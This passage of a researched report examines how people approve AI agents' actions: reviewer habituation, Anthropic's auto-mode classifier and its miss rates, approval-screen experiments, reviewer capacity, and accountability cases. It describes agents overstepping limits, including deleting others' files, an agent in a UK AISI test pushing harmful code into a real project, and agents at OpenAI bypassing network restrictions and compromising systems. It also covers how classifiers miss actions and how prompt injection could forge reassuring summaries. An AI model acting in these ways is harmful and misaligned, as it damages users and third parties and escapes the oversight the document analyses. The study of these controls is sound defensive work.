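People who let an agent act without approving each step may still be supervising it. Anthropic found that newer users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, although many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to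 supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption may also come after a damaging command has run.

Anthropic also has some evidence on actual harm, from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

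Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they could also differ because the pipeline flags different things in the two modes. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or how often people agreed with the model's grades.

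The 6.3% also may not be entirely a failure of human attention. Users in manual mode may have broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, which auto mode sets aside, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

### Do code reviewers become less careful?

Code reviewers usually have more time than someone answering a prompt, because they can read a pull request before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people of pull requests written by agents. Each person had reviewed at least ten. The reviews were made over about seven months of 2025 in public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

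Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last. About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes inspect the next one less closely. Reviewers may instead have approved more changes because the code improved. This is a serious possibility because developers updated all four of the study's main agents during 2025.

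The paper gives several reasons to doubt it. The typical agent-written change did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply reading shorter changes, though size is a crude measure of difficulty and does not measure quality. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. This is good evidence that reviewers did not become more lenient in general, but it would also be expected if agents improved and people did not.

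A better argument is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, while the calendar date had little separate effect. If improvements in the agents had caused the rise, approval should have depended mainly on the date. However, each reviewer's experience increases as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They take this as a sign of less inspection. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would draw fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. They acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

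Some independent evidence supports improvement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) tracked merged pull requests whose changes later led to bugs, and suggests that a decline may reflect more reliable models. However, bugs in newer code have also had less time to appear. Neither study measured how many defects the same reviewers let through early and late in their records, which would be needed to choose between the two explanations.

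Some agent-written changes never reach a reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. In more recent data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Projects that skipped reviews did so more often for changes to tests than for bug fixes, which suggests that they were deciding what to review based on risk. The reviews may have become less thorough, however, as Yu and colleagues claim.

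### Damage that nobody reviewed

An approval system can also fail because the user has turned it off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission. Failures of user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to make a decision.

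A request to run "python3 setup.py" is one example of an uninformative prompt. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Like the signatures on Cigna's batch denials, the approval records a decision without showing that anyone judged the contents.

User review was also the least common of the three sources of failure that Zhong and colleagues considered. The agent's harness contributed to 218 reports and its model to 168, and many reports had more than one cause.

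These numbers don't measure how often reviewers miss dangerous actions, because people post about harm, such as a wiped drive, but seldom about commands they rejected. Of the 290 reports, 83 also describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. An AI agent helped classify the reports, but the researchers first labelled 100 themselves and reviewed the agent's output.

The distinction between the two kinds of failure is still useful. Telling people to pay more attention would not help a user who had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. It also would not help much when a user is asked to approve "python3 setup.py", unless they opened the script.

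People were much better at recognising damage after it had happened. In 83% of the reports that show when the user became aware of the harm, the user noticed immediately. This figure is probably too high, because someone who never notices a loss can't report it. But in 40% of the reports where the outcome is known, the user could not fully reverse the harm.

### When a person was the barrier that held

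People do stop dangerous actions in real work. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, some of which came from sessions where an employee had refused to let the agent proceed. The classifier missed some of the 52, so it may have allowed actions that an employee had caught. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In the August post that made auto mode the default, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

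In July 2026, during a cyber security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no connection to the test, warned the project about the code and, Reuters (2026) reported, stood by the warning when challenged. The project's maintainer then rejected the code.

Demir told Reuters that he had begun to doubt himself and had checked his suspicions with an AI chatbot. He and the maintainer were considering a single change from a stranger and could investigate it before anyone accepted it. A clerk with two hundred payments to approve has much less opportunity to investigate each one.

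AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits human judgement and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, and it found no resulting real-world harm. It describes the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases, because the margin depended on people being vigilant and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The test gave agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so the incident does not show how often agents would attempt similar actions in ordinary use.

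## How can approval be arranged so that people catch more?

A clerk who has to approve every payment will soon stop reading them, so the organisation has to decide which ones she should review. It also controls what her screen shows, how many requests she gets in a day and whether anyone tests that she still catches the bad ones. The evidence on these choices includes good measurements of automated filters, but only one small experiment compares approval screens, and the best-known argument about workload comes from a simulation.

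### Which actions reach a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks any action on a prohibited list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Whoever writes the lists has to consider how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds novelty to these two criteria, and also recommends sending a person any action that affects outsiders or in which the system has low confidence. Novelty matters because people write the lists from past experience, which is a poor guide to new kinds of action. At the manufacturer, the agent could match invoices to orders without asking, since anyone can correct a wrong match. A €300 payment to a supplier that the company has paid every month for years is hard to recover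 but small and familiar. The first payment to a new bank account deserves the clerk's attention even if it is only €300, because a fraud would begin that way.

Reviewers can do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon Web Services lets developers either request a simple confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can change the details before the action runs. With the second option, a clerk who spots a wrong amount could correct it instead of rejecting the payment and waiting for another attempt.

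Reviewers also need the power to stop the agent altogether. *Risks and Controls* lists this alongside revoking the agent's tools and rolling back its work. Many organisations may not have this power. In early results from a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*).

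### Anthropic's auto mode

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and specific actions that the user has chosen to always allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Actions in these two tiers run immediately. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and these actions go to a classifier.

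The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and leaves out tool results because they may contain prompt injections. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and then reasons at length about only the actions it flagged.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless real actions by its employees' agents and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

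When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The user hears about the block only if the agent raises it or the software returns to manual approval, which happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present at that point, the software ends the run. In August, Anthropic added a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside site, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

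Another organisation could instead send everything a similar filter flags to a person. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the filter would flag about 8 of the dangerous actions and 4 of the 990 harmless ones. The person would see about 12 requests, most of them dangerous, and about 2 dangerous actions would run without review. With only the first stage, the person would see about 93 requests, and on average fewer than one dangerous action would get past the filter. The second stage therefore reduces the number of requests by about 80 but lets through roughly one more dangerous action.

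The calculation is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and misses on 52 overeager actions. With a sample of only 52, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 1% share of dangerous actions is also invented. If the real share were much lower, most of the requests sent to the person would be false alarms.

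A person who reviews only what the filter flags cannot catch what it missed, and may approve some of what it caught. If she approved 40% of the dangerous requests in this example, about 5 of the 10 dangerous actions would go through, instead of the 2 the filter missed. She would help only by approving harmless actions that the filter had flagged by mistake. To reduce the misses, the organisation has to send her some actions whether or not the filter flags them. Anthropic itself says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

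### Deciding the scope in advance

Filters do much worse without an explicit statement of what the agent may do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic filters of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The filters approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions outside the permitted scope. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

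In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files connected with a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but this limit was not in the request. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the material the agent had read. Many of these "misses" were therefore decisions that no checker could have made reliably.

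Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and software component the agent could touch. On the 132 actions that had depended on unstated rules, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarms also fell, to 2% or 3%. A stronger checking model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

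Stating the scope in a sentence also changed what the agents attempted. In 384 new runs with this sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. That is a large benefit for a few seconds of a person's time, but the researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a user would first have to think of the restriction.

Yan found that ordinary users often put off such decisions. In one part of the experiment with simulated email and travel tasks, 35 people set standing rules for an assistant before it started work. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later.

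The participants who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with about 60% among people who approved each action individually. When their own rules sent them such an action, they approved it 67% of the time. That figure probably overstates their carelessness, because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and did not see those actions again. But the 20-point gap already counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. The gap may partly reflect who took part, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment.

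The two studies probably got different results because they used different rules. "Ask before spending money" leaves the clerk with the same decision as before, while "pay only suppliers on the approved list, for orders that the purchasing manager has signed" decides most cases.

For another 44 people in Yan's experiment, a model filtered the actions first. It allowed 8 of the 18 and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. Participants blocked 54% of those 7, slightly fewer than the people who reviewed all 18. The session was too short to show much about fatigue, but the result suggests that a shorter queue isn't enough if people still can't tell from the prompt what is wrong.

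### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues, who devised the report.csv example, tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working on email, shared documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

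The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around a statement of what the action and the earlier steps would do together. For report.csv, the statement was that the agent would send the auditor an attachment made from raw invoice rows.

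| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The added benefit of showing the combined consequence instead of the log is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the combined consequence. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They had not registered the analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

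The better screens also made people refuse a few more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 with the combined consequence compared with 10 with the plain prompt. Reviewers do not seem to have simply become more suspicious of everything, since refusals of unsafe requests rose by 37 and refusals of legitimate ones by only 7. The loss still matters in real work, where harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones and refusing one in seven of them would cause frequent disruption. Reviewers would probably refuse fewer once they learned that nearly all requests were legitimate, but they might also miss more of the dangerous ones.

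Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles:

1. Show the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action that will run, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description. If any detail changes after approval, check again.
3. State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it.
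4. Link each part of that statement to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The fourth principle addresses a risk created by the third, which is that a reviewer who relies on a summary will probably approve a bad action if the summary is wrong. The study did not include any deliberately false summaries. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to show tired reviewers harmless-looking summaries. If the manufacturer's agent wrote the text on the clerk's screen, an attacker who took control of the agent through prompt injection could also make that text falsely reassuring.

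One sentence may also be too little for a complicated case. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the combined consequence. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram of how the file came about. They would also send people the cases that their monitor marks as unknown, with a note of the missing evidence, instead of silently blocking those cases.

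A good screen takes time to read. At the median speeds in the study, reviewing 1,000 plain prompts would take about four and a half hours, and reviewing 1,000 combined-consequence screens would take more than nine. Reviewing only the 12 requests left by the filter in the earlier illustration would take under seven minutes, even with combined-consequence screens.

### Showing effects instead of commands

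Approvers sometimes can't tell what an action will do from its exact details alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes "make clean && make" after a user asks it to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The command runs instructions from a file called the Makefile. In one project those instructions delete the build files, and in another they delete the source code and its history.

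Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network switched off. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a report of a few kilobytes. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

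Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects also reduced harm, but it did not reduce false alarms as giving it the observed effects did.

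The approver in these tests was a model, so the tests don't show how well people would do with the same report. The report would at least give people something to judge when an agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", the kind of request that Zhong and colleagues found in public accounts of damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, so that people don't treat all deletions alike.

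A rehearsal works only for effects that stay on the machine, because restoring a snapshot can't reverse a bank transfer. For a payment, the screen would have to use other records. It could show the clerk that the account was added to the supplier file four days ago and has never received a payment from the company.

The order in which the clerk sees information may also matter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own view before they see the agent's, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already read. The clerk might check the purchase order and enter the amount she expects to pay before the screen shows the agent's proposed payment. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may prefer systems that do not require this effort.

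They also favour letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. The manufacturer could show all payments against one order together, which would reveal that three payments of €4,000 were really one of €12,000. Grouping unrelated requests to clear them faster would make reviewers catch less, as with the insurance denials that Cigna's doctors signed in batches.

### How many requests one person can handle

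It seems obvious that sending more actions to a person makes an agent safer, or at least no less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how it could do the reverse. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has handled a certain number of requests, and then becomes less reliable with each further one:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has checked, C is her capacity, and r is her chance of catching a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Her chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

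Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests, with 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. Her reliability averages about 56% over the whole queue, so she catches between 5 and 6 of the 10. Now suppose a filter sends her only 30 of the requests, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. She is still fresh for nearly all of the 30, so she catches almost all of the 8, which is more than she caught without the filter.

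Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, chosen to be difficult, that a language model had scored for risk. The share of dangerous actions that got through, whether the filter or the reviewer missed them, was lowest when the filter sent about two-thirds of all actions to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | Getting through if everything is sent |
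|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious filter sent the reviewer 88% of harmless actions. After 50 harmless actions, she approved the malicious one 40% of the time. With a filter that sent her 26%, the attack began to work only after the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, and by about 250 it succeeded as often as against the cautious filter.

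Turan assumed that attention declines in this way and did not fit the curve to real reviewers, so the finding that too many requests can reduce safety follows largely from the assumption. The best shares are also no guide for other organisations, because about two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. The reviewer in the model never takes a break and makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

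The argument still has some force without the exact numbers. If reading one request makes a reviewer even slightly less careful with the next, an organisation should not send her harmless requests merely to be on the safe side. *Risks and Controls* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, separately for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation should add reviewers, pause less important agents or let the work wait. In many offices it is easier to let the reviewer go faster, but a limit in the harness would prevent that.

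Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, and shifts for long or high-stakes tasks. They would not assign approvals to anyone who benefits from saying yes. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices paid each week has a reason not to check them closely, even when she has few to review.

### Testing the reviewers

When reviewers reject few requests, the agent may be behaving well or the reviewers may not be reading. The most direct way to find out is to plant requests that reviewers should reject and count how many they catch. *Risks and Controls* suggests using synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses.

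The manufacturer might plant 20 false payments over three months, with the harness set to stop them from reaching the bank even if the clerk approves them. If she rejects 18, her estimated catch rate is 90%, although with only 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The manufacturer should include some false payments that the automated filter has missed, and should also count the genuine payments she rejects.

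Real cases can supplement the invented ones. *Risks and Controls* suggests that the organisation give past requests to reviewers who have ample time and compare their answers with the decisions made under normal pressure. The difference shows how much the workload worsens decisions. If the reviewers with ample time also miss a type of fraud, shorter queues won't help, and the organisation has to change the screen or the training.

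Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss planted test cases should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could reuse to judge performance, and that people learn to satisfy a measure. Planted cases are harder to pass without reading them, as long as they vary enough that reviewers can't recognise them.

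Rotation, unlike rest, is meant to preserve reviewers' skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If the clerk processed one day's invoices by hand each month, she would keep a sense of what a normal invoice looks like. Mitchell and colleagues cite early signs that people who use AI lose skill in this way, but they don't cite a trial showing that rotation improves the approval of agents' actions.

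Long runs of approvals are worth auditing. After the clerk has approved 200 payments without a rejection, a colleague could reopen 30 of them and check the invoices. Even if all 30 were correct, the error rate across the run could still be nearly 10%, so the audit is more useful for finding a serious lapse than for ruling one out. It is also worth doing before anyone uses the run as a reason to raise the agent's payment limit.

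Careless approval may also affect what agents learn. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the developer trains the agent on those approvals, and the agent learns to produce more output of that kind.

### Should a person approve every consequential action?

Security specialists disagree about how much approval to leave with people. ISACA reports a governance model in which an agent must stop and get a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation, including a financial transfer, a code deployment or access to sensitive data. The signature proves to an auditor who approved what. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August conference also called for human oversight of high-risk actions.

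Others think this asks too much of people. In *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, Witts (2026) quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who told a security conference in March that a human in the loop is "just too slow" in many defence processes during an attack by agents. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people should audit the rules and guardrails instead of individual transactions. Its example is a reviewer who has to find a 0.05-millimetre deviation in a 10,000-line log.

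Software companies have been moving in the second direction. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan, including the enterprise plans that Anthropic at first left out. Anthropic's staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

The two sides are partly talking about different actions. DeSousa is talking about defending a network, where waiting for approval can itself cause the damage, whereas a payment to a supplier can usually wait an hour. Hardly anyone on the other side wants a person to read 10,000 lines of log. In a submission that the Singapore Consensus describes, Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default, but its standard rules block production deployments, and it advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes. There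 is broad agreement that software should handle routine, reversible actions and that some consequential ones still need a person.

ISACA and ASIS International disagree more about the cases in between. Under the model ISACA describes, someone would sign every transfer, while under ASIS International's, someone would approve the rule for transfers and audit the results. The second approach seems better for small payments to established suppliers. There is fairly strong evidence that people overlook dangerous requests in a routine stream, so requiring a signature on each payment would record who approved it but add little scrutiny.

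The case for signing each large or unusual payment is harder to test. No experiment has yet given experienced reviewers a short queue, a screen that shows the consequences of each request, and dangerous requests that are as rare as in real work. Reviewers with fewer requests should have more attention for each one, but if Bainbridge is right, they may also get worse at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools alone won't solve this, because an interface can't maintain the skills of someone who no longer does the work.

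People who audit rules instead of individual payments still have to understand payments well enough to see what a rule overlooks. Yang and colleagues' results show how much damage an unstated restriction can do. Moving people from reviewing transactions to reviewing rules makes their mistakes rarer but larger, because one bad rule applies to every payment.

The manufacturer has a further reason to have the clerk approve the first payment to a new bank account. She can call the supplier on a number she already has and ask whether the account is theirs, which gives her information that isn't in the invoice or the log. The call takes ten minutes, so she will have time for it only if the other two hundred payments don't need her approval.

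## Who signs off, and who answers when the agent does harm?

Suppose the clerk approves a payment of €18,000 and the money goes to a fraudster. An investigator will find her name first, because it is on the approval. But the head of finance decided that the agent could prepare such payments, a software company built the screen she was looking at, and another company made the model. How much each of them should answer for depends on what they could know and refuse. The law deals mostly with the organisations and less with the individuals in them.

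### What makes a signature more than a formality

An off switch is of little use unless someone is in a position to decide to use it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that this person needs information, authority, independence and time. They write mainly about the companies that develop the most advanced models, but say their questions also apply to a hospital or factory that uses AI.

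A signer has authority only if she can refuse and the refusal takes effect. If the head of finance first hears of the agent after the company has announced it and let the temporary invoice staff go, she can object but can hardly refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker can pull to stop the production line without being punished. They call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They would also count the decisions that changed after a challenge, because a good challenge often makes a stop unnecessary. A team could inflate that number by planting obvious flaws in its plans for the reviewer to find, so somebody should also read a few of the challenges.

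People with authority over an agent can't use it well unless they understand what they are seeing. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The person who signs off on a payments agent needs to know how invoices usually go wrong, and should personally have read some of the agent's trajectories, including failed ones.

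She also needs time. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial had the knowledge and formal authority to refuse, but could not have used either in that time. A release decision can also be rushed if test results arrive the afternoon before launch.

Independence is harder to arrange, because the people who know the work best usually have a stake in it. The head of finance understands payments, but her budget benefits if the agent replaces staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest having someone challenge the decision before she makes it. The challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the release going ahead. The manufacturer could ask an internal auditor to argue against the release and require the head of finance to reply in writing.

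The record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. Everything except what happened afterwards should be recorded before the agent goes live, since an objection written down later could not have changed the decision. For an agent, the record should also identify the version, tools and limits that the signer approved, and any red-team findings that remain unfixed.

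Such a record can protect the signer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any later review to judge the decision rather than its outcome. People could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not to excuse ignoring a warning without a written reason. Judging people by outcomes alone would encourage them to refuse anything difficult, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

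Records can also give false comfort. Shabad (2026) argues in *The three-year test* that an organisation with a complete audit trail may have nobody left who understood a given decision. Shabad's test is whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents. The main example is Danske Bank, whose chief executive resigned in 2018 over a money-laundering scandal. The Danish regulator found that the bank's boards could not answer some of its questions.

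That example partly counts against the test, because the regulator also found that the bank had not documented its decisions well enough. Forbidding documents seems too strict, since an honest executive may forget. A fairer version would let the head of finance open the file and then ask her to explain why she set the agent's limit at €5,000 and what she thought could go wrong. If she can only read the file aloud, she probably did not really make the decision.

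### The moral crumple zone

If a signer lacks these conditions, her signature may do little except give the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

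A fatal crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to relax when the automation worked well. Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful stretches, which people do badly.

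The clerk at the manufacturer is in a similar position. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. An organisation that knows this and still makes a clerk the only safeguard against fraud can expect her to miss some fraudulent payments, which will then carry her signature.

One reply to Elish's worry uses Baum and colleagues' distinction between owing an explanation and deserving blame. On their account, whoever set the agent's purpose and limits answers for it. At the manufacturer this is the head of finance, while the clerk answers only for the checks that were hers to make.

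This moves responsibility towards the people with more control, which seems right, but it may not protect anyone in practice. Employers, newspapers and courts do not always distinguish between explaining a harm and being to blame for it, so the person who explains it may well be blamed.

Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance, by role. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. A reviewer would therefore start from each person's duties, not from who handled the payment last. If the clerk's written duty is to telephone the supplier before the first payment to a new account, and she did so, she has met that duty even if the fraudster had also taken over the supplier's telephone line.

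Roles fixed in advance can also be unfair. A company could write "responsible for all errors by the payments agent" into a junior employee's job description, deliberately making that person a crumple zone. Assigning roles in advance works only if the duty comes with the power to carry it out. Baum and colleagues therefore accept that an organisation should delay deploying a system if nobody can genuinely oversee it. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want a named person behind each decision, so that a committee cannot obscure who made it, but they do not want one person to be held responsible for the failure of a whole institution.

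Assigning roles in writing protects the clerk more than distinguishing explanation from blame does, because she can point to her duty and show that she met it. This has to happen before the agent goes live, when nobody yet knows who will need the protection.

### What courts have decided

Organisations sometimes try to shift responsibility from the operator to the software. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could book a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

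Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

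The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might also have issued the refund. Still, the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as well to an agent, because a company that gives software the power to act has even less basis for claiming that the software is separate from it. But Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that could show it tested carefully, considered the decision to release and corrected errors quickly might do better under the same rule, so its release records could matter in court.

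The company that made the software can also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against older, Black and disabled people. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone to whom they had delegated part of their work. In May 2025, the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These early procedural rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but they make it harder for a software maker to assume that only its customers will be held responsible.

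### Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

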